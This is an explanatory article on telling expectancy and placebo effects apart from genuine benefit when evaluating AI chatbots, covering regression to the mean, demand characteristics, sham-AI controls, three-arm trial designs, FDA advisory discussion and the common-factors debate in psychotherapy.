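# Separating expectancy effects from genuine benefit when evaluating AI helpfulness

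## What expectancy effects are and how they enter a measured benefit

An expectancy effect is a change in an outcome, or in how someone reports it, that comes from what the person expects a tool or treatment to do. Doctors see it in trials where patients improve on sugar pills, and psychotherapists have argued for decades about how much of their success it explains. The same question now applies to AI assistants, chiefly chatbots that run on large language models (systems trained to produce text). *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, 2026) cites a British study in which 37% of adults had used such tools for emotional or mental health support. Users often say the chatbot helped, and they may well be right. But a person who opens a chatbot also hopes for a benefit, spends time thinking about the problem and lets some days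 pass, and any of these can bring an improvement without help from the model.

Suppose a teacher has felt low for a month. She downloads a chatbot, fills in a mood questionnaire, talks to it most evenings for two weeks, and fills in the questionnaire again. Her score is better, she feels better, and she credits the chatbot. At least seven things other than the chatbot could have improved her score.

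### Other reasons for feeling better

Some measured improvement would happen without a chatbot. Low moods often lift by themselves, which researchers call natural recovery or spontaneous improvement. People also tend to look for help when they feel worse than usual, so their next measurement will probably be closer to their own average whatever they do in between. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* gives this regression to the mean as a standard reason why useless treatments get credit. Measurement error has the same effect when a study admits only people who score above a cut-off, because some of them scored too high by chance and their scores fall the second time. Repeated testing also changes people's answers. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* reviews mixed evidence of "initial elevation", in which people report more negative states early in a study than later, for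 no apparent reason.

These changes can be large. *Not just spontaneous remission* (Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the questionnaires that 8,744 patients of an internet psychiatry clinic in Stockholm filled in when they referred themselves and again at the start of treatment. Before therapy began, depression scores fell by an effect size of 0.38 and insomnia scores by 0.58. (An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.) Patients who had waited for months improved hardly more than those who had waited for days. Huhn and colleagues estimate that the passage of time explains about 19% of the drop in depression and 8% of the drop in insomnia. The rest could come from regression to the mean, reactions to the questionnaire or relief at finally talking to a clinician,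 and the data cannot separate these. Social anxiety did not fall on one of the two questionnaires that measured it, so subtracting a standard amount would be a mistake.

A before-and-after comparison can give a chatbot too much credit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 254 adults either to one session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot that challenges painful beliefs about a breakup, or to surveys only. Among those who answered after a week, chatbot users had improved by 9.23 points on a distress scale and the survey-only group by 3.68. After about a month, the figures were 9.84 and 7.26. Without the survey-only group, the chatbot would have seemed responsible for all 9.84 points, yet people who never used it improved nearly three quarters as much. The breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, so one week of ordinary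 healing is unlikely to explain the whole 3.68-point drop. Initial elevation more likely explains part of it.

The remaining explanations depend on the chatbot, but not on how sophisticated it is. The teacher now spends twenty minutes an evening on her own state of mind and gets messages asking how she is. Such attention can help by itself. People also respond to being observed and assessed, which *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* lists as the Hawthorne effect. Novelty can also add to the measured benefit, and a two-week study may end before it fades. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites an experiment in which interest in a task dropped after the second interaction with a chatbot, compared with a human partner, and *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) notes that people often abandon self-tracking devices once the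 novelty fades.

Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, argues that chatbots are well suited to raising expectations because they answer quickly, in fluent and confident prose with signs of empathy. The argument is plausible, but Blease adds that direct evidence from digital settings is still lacking.

Finally, the teacher may be telling the researchers what they would like to hear. Demand characteristics are cues that tell participants what result the researchers hope for and lead them to supply it. The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the idea some sixty years ago, after noticing how eagerly volunteers played the "good subject", according to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*. The average effect seems small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled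 252 effect sizes from 52 studies and found a shift of g = 0.21 toward the hoped-for result, with wide variation. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of 2,252 online participants what the experimenters expected. Participants took in the message, but it did not detectably change how much money they gave away, how they judged a moral dilemma or how they felt about social groups. This result is more reassuring for online surveys in general than for chatbot studies, because none of the three tasks asked people to rate a product they had just used for two weeks.

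### Expecting, reporting and doing better

The teacher expected to do better, reports that she did better, and perhaps did do better. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, separated these three things with a sham AI, a system that experimenters describe to users as AI assistance but that does nothing to help. Participants solved word puzzles, and some of them heard that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, though no AI was running. The people who believed in it expected to perform better and kept that belief after finishing. In a follow-up experiment they also rated their own performance higher. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of people who expected no support.

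With a puzzle, a programming job or an exam, a researcher can measure the result separately from what the person reports. Mood and pain are harder to measure because the person's report is the main evidence of the outcome. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to link one cue with mild heat and another with strong heat. When the experimenters then paired both cues with the same medium heat, pain was 20% lower after the cue for mild heat. Activity also changed in brain regions that respond to temperature, which is evidence that the volunteers were not just being polite, although Atlas stresses that brain measures cannot replace people's own ratings. So if the teacher feels less low because she expected to, her mood has really improved, but the questionnaire cannot distinguish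 this from a case where her mood is unchanged and she ticks a better box to please the researchers.

### Placebo response and placebo effect

Medicine distinguishes a placebo response from a placebo effect, but writers often misuse the terms. A placebo response is all the change seen in people who receive an inactive treatment, including change that would have happened anyway. A placebo effect is the part of that response caused by expectation, conditioning or similar psychological processes. Conditioning is learning by association. For example, someone whose headaches have often eased after taking a white pill may feel relief from any white pill. A group of 29 placebo researchers endorsed the distinction between response and effect in 2018, according to Kirsch (2019) in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*. However, *European Headache Federation recommendations for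 placebo and nocebo terminology* records that one member of its panel used the two terms the other way round.

The improvement within a placebo group measures only the placebo response. Patients on sugar pills recover naturally, regress to the mean and react to questionnaires just as other patients do, and all of that is in their before-and-after change. To find the placebo effect, as Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, explains, a researcher needs a further group that receives no treatment:

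placebo effect = change in the placebo group − change in the untreated group

Most clinical trials have no untreated group, because their sponsors want to know whether a drug beats a placebo and care less about why patients on placebo improved. These trials therefore cannot measure the size of the placebo effect, but people often cite them as if they did. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, searched the website of the medical journal *BMJ* for "placebo effect" and found this mistake in 90% of the articles.

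Negative expectations can also make outcomes worse, which is called a nocebo effect. Benedetti describes trials of migraine drugs in which patients on placebo tended to report the side effects of whichever drug the trial was testing. For example, patients on placebo reported memory difficulties, a known side effect of anticonvulsants, only in the anticonvulsant trials. Blease suggests that chatbots could have nocebo effects on people who distrust them or fear that their advice is wrong. If so, a study that recruits sceptics could understate what a model can do.

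### The model and the belief as separate causes

A little notation keeps the two causes apart. Let Y(m, b) be a person's outcome, with higher values better. Here m is 1 if the model is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is 1 if the user believes that it is present and 0 if not. Four situations follow:

- Y(1,1): the person uses a real AI product and knows it.
- Y(0,1): the person uses a sham AI and takes it for real.
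- Y(0,0): the person has no AI and knows it.
- Y(1,0): the person gets help from a model without knowing. Something like this happened when Koko, an online support company, let users believe that people had written replies which ChatGPT had generated, an episode that Blease recounts. (Those users did expect help, only from a human, so b = 0 does not always mean expecting nothing.)

Nobody can observe one person in all four situations at once, so researchers compare group averages. *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) applies a similar scheme to vaccines, with separate variables for the injection and for what people hear about it.

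An ordinary comparison of users with non-users estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), provided that chance decides who gets the product. (If people choose for themselves, the groups may differ from the start, and that difference gets into the result too.) Natural recovery, regression to the mean and repeated testing affect both groups and cancel out. Belief does not cancel, because the users have both the model and the belief and the non-users have neither:

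Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The left bracket is the model's effect on people who already believe in it, and the right bracket is the effect of belief alone, without the model. A total of 5 points could be 5 + 0, 0 + 5, or even 8 − 3, since belief can also make the user's results worse. Stensrud and colleagues point out that people who know they have had a vaccine may take fewer precautions. Similarly, a programmer who thinks an assistant has checked her code may stop checking it herself.

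We can also split the total into [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)], which starts with the model's effect on people who do not know about it. The two splits give the same shares only if the model's effect is the same with or without belief. For example, a chatbot's one useful feature might be a breathing exercise that only people who trust the chatbot bother to do. Neither the model nor belief then has any effect alone, so the first split attributes the whole benefit to the model and the second attributes it all to belief. Both calculations are correct, but only a study that covers all four situations could show that the benefit requires the model and belief together.

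Drug research suggests that belief matters even when the treatment is real. Kirsch describes a trial in which everyone had social anxiety and received the same antidepressant. Researchers told about half of them the truth and told the others that they were taking an active placebo, a drug that has side effects but does nothing for the condition. Anxiety improved twice as much in the group told the truth. In the notation, m was 1 for both groups and only b differed.

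Belief also comes in degrees, and Stensrud and colleagues let it take any value from 0 to 1. This matters for blinded trials, in which participants or assessors don't know who received which condition. Participants in a blinded trial know they may have the placebo, so their belief is probably somewhere in the middle, while customers who pay for a chatbot have no such doubt. A blinded trial can therefore be fair and still misjudge the benefit in ordinary use.

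### Three groups and their differences

In a hypothetical trial of a mood chatbot, researchers randomly assign people to a waiting list, a sham or the real product. After two weeks, the waiting-list group has improved by 2 points, the sham group by 5 and the product group by 7. The waiting list and the sham are both control conditions. A control condition is whatever a comparison group receives, which may be nothing, a waiting list, usual care, a sham or another treatment. The sham here is a digital placebo, an app that looks like the one being tested but lacks the supposed active part or has something weaker in its place.

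The waiting list's 2 points cover natural recovery, regression to the mean and repeated testing. They may also be too low, because people who wait for help sometimes put off helping themselves, which *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* warns may prolong symptoms. Krogsbøll and colleagues add that untreated patients may feel deprived and rate themselves worse as a result. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, see considerable evidence that comparisons with waiting lists exaggerate the benefit of psychotherapy, though the exact causes are unclear. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested the effect of the waiting list directly. They gave all 185 problem drinkers in a trial the same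 feedback materials and told some of them that they were on a waiting list, so that only the label differed.

The sham's 3-point lead over the waiting list includes more than a placebo effect. Sham users expected to improve, but they also opened a new app every evening and monitored their own mood, so the lead combines expectation with attention, novelty and self-monitoring. It also includes any effect of wanting to please the researchers. If being on the waiting list held people back by a point, that accounts for one of the 3 points.

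The real product's 2-point lead over the sham is the best estimate of what the model contributes, but only if the sham is matched, meaning equal to the real product in time, attention, appearance and the expectations it raises. If users find the sham dull and guess that it is a sham, some of the 2 points come from belief. A sham can also make the real product look worse than it is by helping users itself. Krogsbøll and colleagues set aside a trial of treatment for nausea in children because the "placebo" consisted of talks about the child's daily life, which may have been quite reassuring. A sham chatbot that asks friendly questions could help in the same way. Even with a perfect sham, the comparison measures only Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the model's contribution for people who believe in it.

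Real trials with three groups vary widely. Krogsbøll and colleagues combined 37 of them, mostly of psychological and physical treatments such as cognitive behaviour therapy and acupuncture. Kirsch reports a single antidepressant trial in which all patients received supportive care along with a drug, a placebo pill or no pill.

| Improvement | Waiting list, untreated or care only | Sham or placebo | Real product or treatment |
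|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbot trial (points) | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Krogsbøll and colleagues, 37 trials (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Antidepressant trial in Kirsch (points) | 1.37 | 7.59 | 10.05 |

The difference between the left and middle columns is about 20% of the treated patients' improvement in the 37 trials and about 62% in the antidepressant trial. Neither percentage can be applied to chatbots, because the share depends on the condition, the treatment and the sham.

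How many of the invented trial's 7 points count as genuine benefit depends partly on values, and there are three competing views. The first two come from psychotherapy, where researchers distinguish a treatment's specific ingredients, which are the parts that should help according to its theory, from common factors that most treatments share, such as expectation, a trusted helper, empathy and a plausible explanation. The first view is that an AI product should get credit only for what it adds to a matched sham, which is 2 points here. The second is that expectation and relationship are part of how such help works, so most of the 5-point lead over the waiting list may count. The third is that the product should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have used, such as a friend, a search engine or another app, and the invented trial has no group for that comparison.

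## The view that AI must beat a matched sham

Under the specific-ingredients standard, the strictest of the three views, the mood chatbot in the invented trial gets credit for only 2 of its 7 points. People who hold this view can accept that the other 5 points are real. They argue that those points are no reason to choose the model because they don't depend on it.

If a simple script helped people as much as a large language model, they could get the same benefit from something cheaper that could not make up medical advice. Developers also need to know whether the benefit comes from the model or the marketing, since otherwise they may spend years improving a part that doesn't matter. The psychologist Daniel Simons made a similar point about brain-training games to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Simons accepts that placebo effects can help people, but doesn't want anyone to change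 school curricula or sell games to the elderly based on expectations alone.

### From pills to software

The standard comes from drug trials. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers make a placebo pill that looks exactly like the real one and tell all participants that they may get either. If nobody can tell the pills apart, both groups have the same hopes, the same attention from staff and the same natural recovery, so any difference between them comes from the drug. This blinding sometimes fails, for instance when side effects reveal who is taking the real drug.

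People who hold this view extend it to software because the reasoning doesn't depend on chemistry. American regulators already treat some health apps as medical devices, and device trials have long used shams. But Lutz and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that develops such apps, reviewed 14 trials of software treatments and found that only about half had used a sham. Most of the others compared the product with a waiting list or usual care, so their participants knew whether they were getting the new treatment.

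### Why an active control group is not enough

A common compromise is an active control, in which the control group does some other activity. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that this is better than giving people nothing but does not rule out a placebo effect. Someone who takes a pill cannot see what is in it, but people who use a brain-training program for ten hours know what kind of training it was, as Simons noted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies*. They then form expectations about what the training should improve.

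The two groups must expect the same improvement on the same outcome. Suppose one group plays a fast shooting game and the other a puzzle game. Both may expect to benefit equally overall, but the first group might expect faster reactions and the second better spatial reasoning. If the researchers then test reaction speed, the shooting game has an unfair advantage. Boot and colleagues found that almost no psychological studies matched expectations, and called this a "fundamental design flaw" that affects research on mental health and education as well as games. They recommend measuring what each group expects, which takes little more than a few extra questions.

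Unequal expectations could produce a false result, but evidence from brain training is mixed on whether they often do.

Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2016. They put up two flyers on campus. One advertised a study of "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and stated that such training can increase fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on existing knowledge. The other offered course credit and left out the study's purpose (Cosmos, *Is brain training a sham?*). Fifty people signed up, 25 through each flyer. They all took intelligence tests, trained for one hour and took more tests the next day (Jarrett, 2016, *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?*). The training was a memory task in which people follow a stream of sounds and a stream of images and report when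 an item repeats one from a few steps earlier.

According to the abstract reproduced in *placebo effects in brain training* (Bownds, 2016), people who had answered the suggestive flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points after one hour of training, while the others did not improve. One hour is too short for the training itself to raise intelligence. Both groups did equally well on the training task, so the suggestive flyer had not simply attracted people who tried harder at it.

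However, participants chose which flyer to answer. Those who answered the suggestive one believed more strongly that intelligence can grow, and they may have believed it before they saw the flyer. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021) reports an earlier attempt to repeat the experiment with the same recruitment method and sample size. In that attempt the two groups held similar beliefs about intelligence, and neither improved. Liu and colleagues then used a suggestive poster to recruit 50 students in Nanjing, half of whom believed strongly that intelligence can grow and half of whom doubted it. Again neither group improved on the test of fluid intelligence. The Nanjing study used a different training task, and all these samples are small, but a gain of 5 to 10 IQ points from a flyer now looks doubtful.

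*Expectation effects in working memory training* (Parong, Seitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a stronger test with about 125 people. Participants trained over several sessions on either a memory task or a trivia game. Within each group, the experimenters tried to lead some people to expect improvement and others to expect decline, by telling them so and giving them experiences that seemed to confirm it. The negative message only lowered expectations to neutral, since most people assume that brain training works. This design separates the training from the belief, much as the Y(m, b) notation does.

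Right after training, people with positive expectations did better across ten cognitive tests than people with negative ones, and people who had practised the memory task did better than people who had played trivia. The two effects were similar in size, although the expectation effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044, in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction). When the researchers told participants the truth about the study and tested them again, the training effect was still significant but the expectation effect was not. This is weak support for the specific-ingredients standard. It suggests that benefits from expectation may be less durable once people know the truth, but a sample of this size could easily have missed a real but smaller expectation effect.

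But a much larger body of data suggests that expectations do not strongly affect test scores. If they did, people in active control groups should improve more than people who do nothing, because some of them will think their activity helps. *Quantifying the Difference between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions* (Au, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) examined 34 meta-analyses covering more than 1,000 studies, then 42 studies that had used both kinds of control group, and found no meaningful difference in either analysis. Expectations may hardly affect cognitive tests, or the control activities may have been too unconvincing to raise expectations, as Boot and colleagues complained. Goncalves (2026) still lists trials on both sides.

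These results may not apply to chatbots. Most of the brain training evidence concerns test scores, and expectations may have more influence on how people rate their own mood.

### Applying the standard to AI

Kosch and colleagues, who ran the word-puzzle experiments with a sham AI, want placebo controls to become normal in research on how people use computers. In a typical user study, participants try a new AI system and an older one and can easily tell which is which. The instructions may even describe the new system's advantages. Kosch and colleagues would instead compare the new system with one that only appears to have the new function. They searched a large library of computing research for papers that mentioned placebos and found 27 relevant ones, but only 4 compared a working system with a sham. The share among all user studies is probably far smaller, because the search could only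 find papers that mentioned placebos.

Druart and five co-authors, including the psychiatrist John Torous and the placebo researcher Charlotte Blease, apply the same standard to health chatbots. They argue that many trials are "undermatched", as when a trial compares a lively chatbot that answers at any hour with a page of health information. In their view, a good control may have to match the chatbot's appearance, notifications and level of interaction, as well as the time people spend on it.

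To find out how common the problem is, the team plans to collect trials published since January 2023 that test chatbots based on large language models. Two reviewers will record what each trial's control group received, whether the researchers justified that choice, and whether the control dealt adequately with placebo responses and placebo effects. They will also check whether trials with weaker controls report positive results more often. The team had not begun full screening when the protocol appeared in March 2026, so the claim that many chatbot trials have poorly matched controls was still a hypothesis, though a plausible one given the record of earlier health apps.

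In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside experts for advice on mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, but none for mental health. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) notes that patients in behavioural health trials respond strongly to placebos, so trials typically use a sham or active control that matches the device "in all aspects, except for the specific therapeutic element". It lists time spent, ease of use and similar content among the things to match. This is very close to the matched-sham standard, but the agency prepared the document for discussion, not as official guidance.

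The committee considered an imaginary prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members felt waiting lists "may not be ideal" as controls. The FDA's later minutes, the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), record support for "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". Torous, who sat on the committee, also questioned the Peterson Health Technology Institute's favourable assessment of digital tools for depression and anxiety, because many of the underlying studies had used waiting lists or inactive controls. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, agreed that the concern was valid and offered to share results by type of control.

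A trial could satisfy the committee's remark without a sham by comparing the chatbot with a human therapist or an existing app instead of a waiting list. The experts clearly disliked waiting lists, the weakest kind of control, but they did not settle which stronger kind a company should use.

### Whether a sham conversation is possible

The main objection is that a matched sham may be impossible to build. A manufacturer can leave the drug out of a pill without changing how the pill looks, but it is much harder to remove the part of a conversation that helps and keep the rest. Lutz and colleagues describe this dilemma for psychological treatments in general. If the control treatment is warm, structured and supportive, it already contains much of what may make therapy work. If designers remove those qualities, participants may find the treatment implausible and guess that they are in the control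 group.

Apps have the same problem in less obvious ways. Lutz and colleagues point out that using an engaging app every day resembles behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression in which patients schedule enjoyable activities. A sham that people enjoy enough to keep using may therefore treat them a little. In guidance that Lutz and colleagues quote, the FDA concedes that it may be hard to build a control that looks like the real device "but delivers no therapy". Au and colleagues think that removing the memory component from memory training while keeping the training believable is "perhaps even impossible".

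For chatbots, researchers must also decide which part of the treatment is active. Suppose a company believes that its chatbot works because it teaches cognitive behaviour therapy. It could build a sham by instructing the same language model to chat about films. The comparison would test the therapy technique, but both groups would still be talking to a fluent and attentive model. To test the contribution of the model itself, the company would have to replace it with something like a fixed set of replies, and many users would soon notice. Under Druart's protocol, a language model is an active ingredient whenever it writes text for patients that is meant to contribute to the treatment, even if it only rephrases something. The sham that chats about films would therefore count as active.

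Defenders have several answers. Some researchers think that shams are easier to build for software than for ordinary therapy, Lutz and colleagues note, because no human therapist is there to confound the results. Blease and Druart gave a 2026 paper the title *Difficulty is not an ethical exemption*. But the most useful answer is that even an imperfect sham narrows the range of explanations. If the effects simply add up, then:

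product's lead over the sham = M − A + E

Here M is what the model contributes for people who believe in it, A is any help the sham gives by accident, and E is any extra benefit product users get because they expect more than sham users do. The product's lead in the invented trial was 2 points. If the sham was as convincing as the product, E is zero and the model contributes at least 2 points. If the sham was unconvincing but gave no help, A is zero and the model contributes at most 2 points.

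A trial could include both kinds of sham. If the product beat a friendly, convincing sham by 2 points and a dull, inactive one by 4, the model's contribution would be between 2 and 4 points. This range is much more informative than a comparison with a waiting list.

This answer is convincing as long as researchers know which fault their sham has. A sham that is both somewhat helpful and somewhat unconvincing could make the result too low or too high. Asking participants what they expect, as Boot and colleagues recommend, helps with E, but people cannot always report their expectations. Parong and colleagues cite experiments in which a placebo relieved pain even though participants did not report expecting relief. A is even harder to isolate, because comparing the sham with no treatment would combine the sham's accidental help with the effect of expecting it to work.

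There is also disagreement about whether to subtract A at all. If a sham chatbot makes people feel better by asking kind questions, this counts as a fault in the control under the matched-sham standard, but many psychotherapists would regard it as part of the treatment.

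## The view that expectation and relationship are part of the help

The sham chatbot in the invented trial beat the waiting list by 3 points, none of which count as benefit under the matched-sham standard. Many psychotherapists would count most of them. They think that someone who trusts a helper, feels understood and expects to recover is already getting treatment, because therapy works largely through these things.

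Laska et al. (2014), who defend the common-factors approach, say psychologists should not discard treatments with good trial evidence, although people sometimes take the approach to mean that technique is useless. They object that colleagues often dismiss the evidence for common factors as "unscientific".

### From the Dodo bird to the contextual model

*The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) traces the idea to the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig, who observed in 1936 that different therapies seemed to get similar results and suspected that they worked through something they shared. He compared them to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who are told by the Dodo that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Psychologists still call the claim that all therapies work equally well the Dodo bird verdict.

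The psychiatrist Jerome Frank developed the idea in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). He thought all therapies offer a working relationship with a therapist, a believable explanation of the problem, a structured procedure or ritual, and a setting that people associate with healing. In 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues brought the Dodo bird verdict to wider attention with a review of studies comparing therapies. They found few significant differences.

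The most developed version of this view today is psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model. Suppose the teacher with low mood sees a human therapist. The two must first form enough of a bond to work together. Wampold thinks therapy can then help her in three ways. Contact with a caring person who is genuine with her may do her good by itself, especially if she has few such people in her life. Wampold calls this the real relationship. The therapist also explains why she feels low and what she can do about it, which gives her reason to expect improvement. And the treatment gets her to do healthy things, such as seeing friends or questioning harsh thoughts about herself.

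Wampold contrasts this with a medical model of therapy, in which questioning harsh thoughts would repair a specific fault that causes the depression. In the contextual model, questioning those thoughts is one healthy activity among many, and another therapy's exercises might help as much. But the therapist does need some exercises, partly because they make the promise of improvement believable. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015), in *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*, therefore suggest that the choice between common and specific factors may be false, since neither can exist without the other.

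### Experiments that vary warmth

Researchers cannot easily test in therapy itself whether the relationship causes recovery. Wampold (2021), in *Healing in a Social Context*, points out that therapists cannot deliver therapy without a relationship, and that forbidding some of them to show empathy would be unethical. Wampold therefore looks at placebo treatments, where researchers can vary the relationship without specific ingredients confusing the result.

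Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, with patients who had irritable bowel syndrome. One group continued with usual care, and the other two received sham acupuncture with a device that never pierced the skin. The acupuncturists were matter-of-fact and said little to one sham group. With the other, they were warm and began with a 45-minute conversation about the illness, though they could not give advice. After three weeks, moderate or substantial improvement was reported by 3% of the usual-care group, 20% of the matter-of-fact group and 37% of the warm group. The ritual added 17 percentage points and the warmth another 17. Researchers who tested real acupuncture against the warm sham would have subtracted all 34 points from their estimate of its benefit.

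Warmth can also add to a real treatment. In a trial for chronic back pain that Wampold describes, patients received either real or sham electrical therapy from a practitioner who was either attentive or distant. The attentive practitioner got better results with both. Most of this evidence consists of patients' own reports, which politeness can bias, but another experiment measured a physical response. A doctor pricked volunteers' skin with histamine and then applied a placebo cream, and the swelling shrank fastest when the doctor acted both warm and competent.

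The effect looks much smaller in ordinary medicine. A meta-analysis of trials that deliberately changed the relationship between clinician and patient found an average effect of only 0.11. Wampold acknowledges this figure but notes that most of the trials had other purposes. That is fair, but it means only a handful of experiments support a large effect.

### Comparing rival therapies

If common factors produce most of the benefit, serious therapies should get similar results whatever their techniques. Wampold and colleagues tested this in 1997 by pooling trials that compared any two therapies, and found no significant difference. This method makes the sign of each difference arbitrary. If psychodynamic therapy, which explores inner conflicts, beats cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), the result is positive for one and negative for the other, so the analyst must either count every difference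 as positive or choose the signs at random.

More recent meta-analyses avoid the problem by comparing one named therapy with its rivals. Cuijpers and colleagues collected those published since 2010 that included at least ten comparisons, and some of their results appear below. Supportive therapists listen and encourage but teach no technique, and befriending is friendly conversation. In eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), patients recall a trauma while following a movement with their eyes.

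| Condition | Comparison | Lead (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT over supportive therapy | 0.10 |
| Depression | Other therapies over non-directive supportive therapy | 0.20 |
| Eating disorders | CBT over other therapies | 0.31 |
| Psychotic disorders | Other therapies over befriending | 0.37 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | EMDR over CBT | 0.43 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Trauma-focused CBT over other therapies | 0.48 |

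All of these except the 0.10 are statistically significant. For depression, a rough estimate of the smallest difference that matters to patients is 0.24, so the Dodo bird verdict holds up fairly well there, but less well for trauma and psychosis. If chatbots resemble therapists in this respect, a program that only offers friendly conversation might help with low mood nearly as much as one that teaches a technique, but this would not follow for more severe conditions.

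Defenders of the common-factors view have two explanations for such gaps. One is that some of the treatments that did worse were never meant to work. *Psychotherapy Works* (Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "nondirective therapy" whose therapists could not offer suggestions, advice or coping methods. It argues that a fair test should include only bona fide therapies, which trained therapists would offer in earnest, and that differences among these are small or negligible. The same objection would presumably apply to many sham chatbots. The other explanation is that researchers tend to get better results for the therapy they believe in. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between this allegiance and the outcome.

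Weak comparison treatments and researcher allegiance are both real problems, but weak comparisons cannot explain why EMDR beat CBT, because each is a bona fide treatment. Allegiance might explain it, although a theory becomes hard to test when its defenders can attribute every unwelcome difference to a bad comparison or a biased researcher.

Even equal results would not prove that therapies work in the same way. Changing a patient's thoughts may improve her relationships, and vice versa, so two therapies could focus on different problems and lead to the same recovery. Most trials were also too small to find modest differences. Cuijpers and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 548 patients to detect a difference of 0.24. In 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy, the average was 52 patients, enough to detect only a very large difference of 0.79. Sanders (2026)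 still describes the verdict as controversial in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*.

### Removing or adding one component

Component studies test specific ingredients more directly. In a dismantling study, researchers compare a full therapy with a version that lacks one part, and in an additive study, they compare an existing therapy with a version that has a new part. A trial that compared a CBT chatbot with the sham that talks about films would work like a dismantling study.

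Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 component studies in 2001 and found no significant difference between fuller and reduced treatments, as the common-factors view predicts. In 2013, Bell and colleagues pooled 66 studies and found that removing a part made no significant difference, but adding one brought a small benefit. That benefit seemed to grow after treatment ended, though a reanalysis did not confirm the growth. Most recently, Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 16 studies of depression and found that full treatments beat reduced ones by an effect size of 0.21.

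The earlier null results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the depression meta-analysis, all but one of the studies had less than a fifth of the participants they needed. The exception, which added training in emotion regulation to CBT, found a benefit. Averaging across studies that each remove something different could also hide the effect of one essential ingredient among several useless ones. But only one of the 16 depression studies had a low risk of bias, so the 0.21 is not solid evidence for specific ingredients either.

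### The therapeutic alliance

The most studied common factor is the therapeutic alliance, which consists of the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement about the goals and tasks of therapy. A 2011 meta-analysis of about 200 studies found that patients with stronger alliances had better outcomes. The link is very consistent but modest. The 2018 update, which Flückiger and colleagues summarise, covers 295 studies and more than 30,000 patients, and puts the correlation at r = 0.278, which means that alliance and outcome share about 8% of their variation.

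Improvement may also partly cause a better alliance. If the teacher starts to feel better in the second week, she will probably think more highly of her therapist. Or perhaps people who get on well with everyone form better alliances and also recover more easily.

Flückiger and colleagues found that, in 66 studies, adjusting for patients' characteristics at the start of therapy reduced the correlation between alliance and outcome only from 0.25 to 0.22. They also found, in data on individual patients from 17 studies, that early in therapy a better alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* also cites support from instrumental variable analysis, a method that uses something that changes the alliance and could affect recovery only through it. Together,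 these findings make it likely that the alliance does some good. But the two-way pattern means that the simple correlation includes some of the effect of recovery on the alliance, and adjusting for measured characteristics cannot remove the influence of unmeasured ones.

Cuijpers and colleagues set a higher bar for showing that a factor causes recovery. Researchers should find that the factor changes before symptoms do, that more of it brings more improvement, and that no third variable explains both. They should also have support from experiments and a convincing theory. Cuijpers and colleagues judge that no factor, common or specific, meets these criteria. CBT, for example, is supposed to relieve depression by changing distorted thinking, but on most measures patients' thinking changes about as much in other therapies and with antidepressants. Changed thinking may be how people recover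 whatever the treatment, or distorted thinking may be just another symptom that goes away with the depression.

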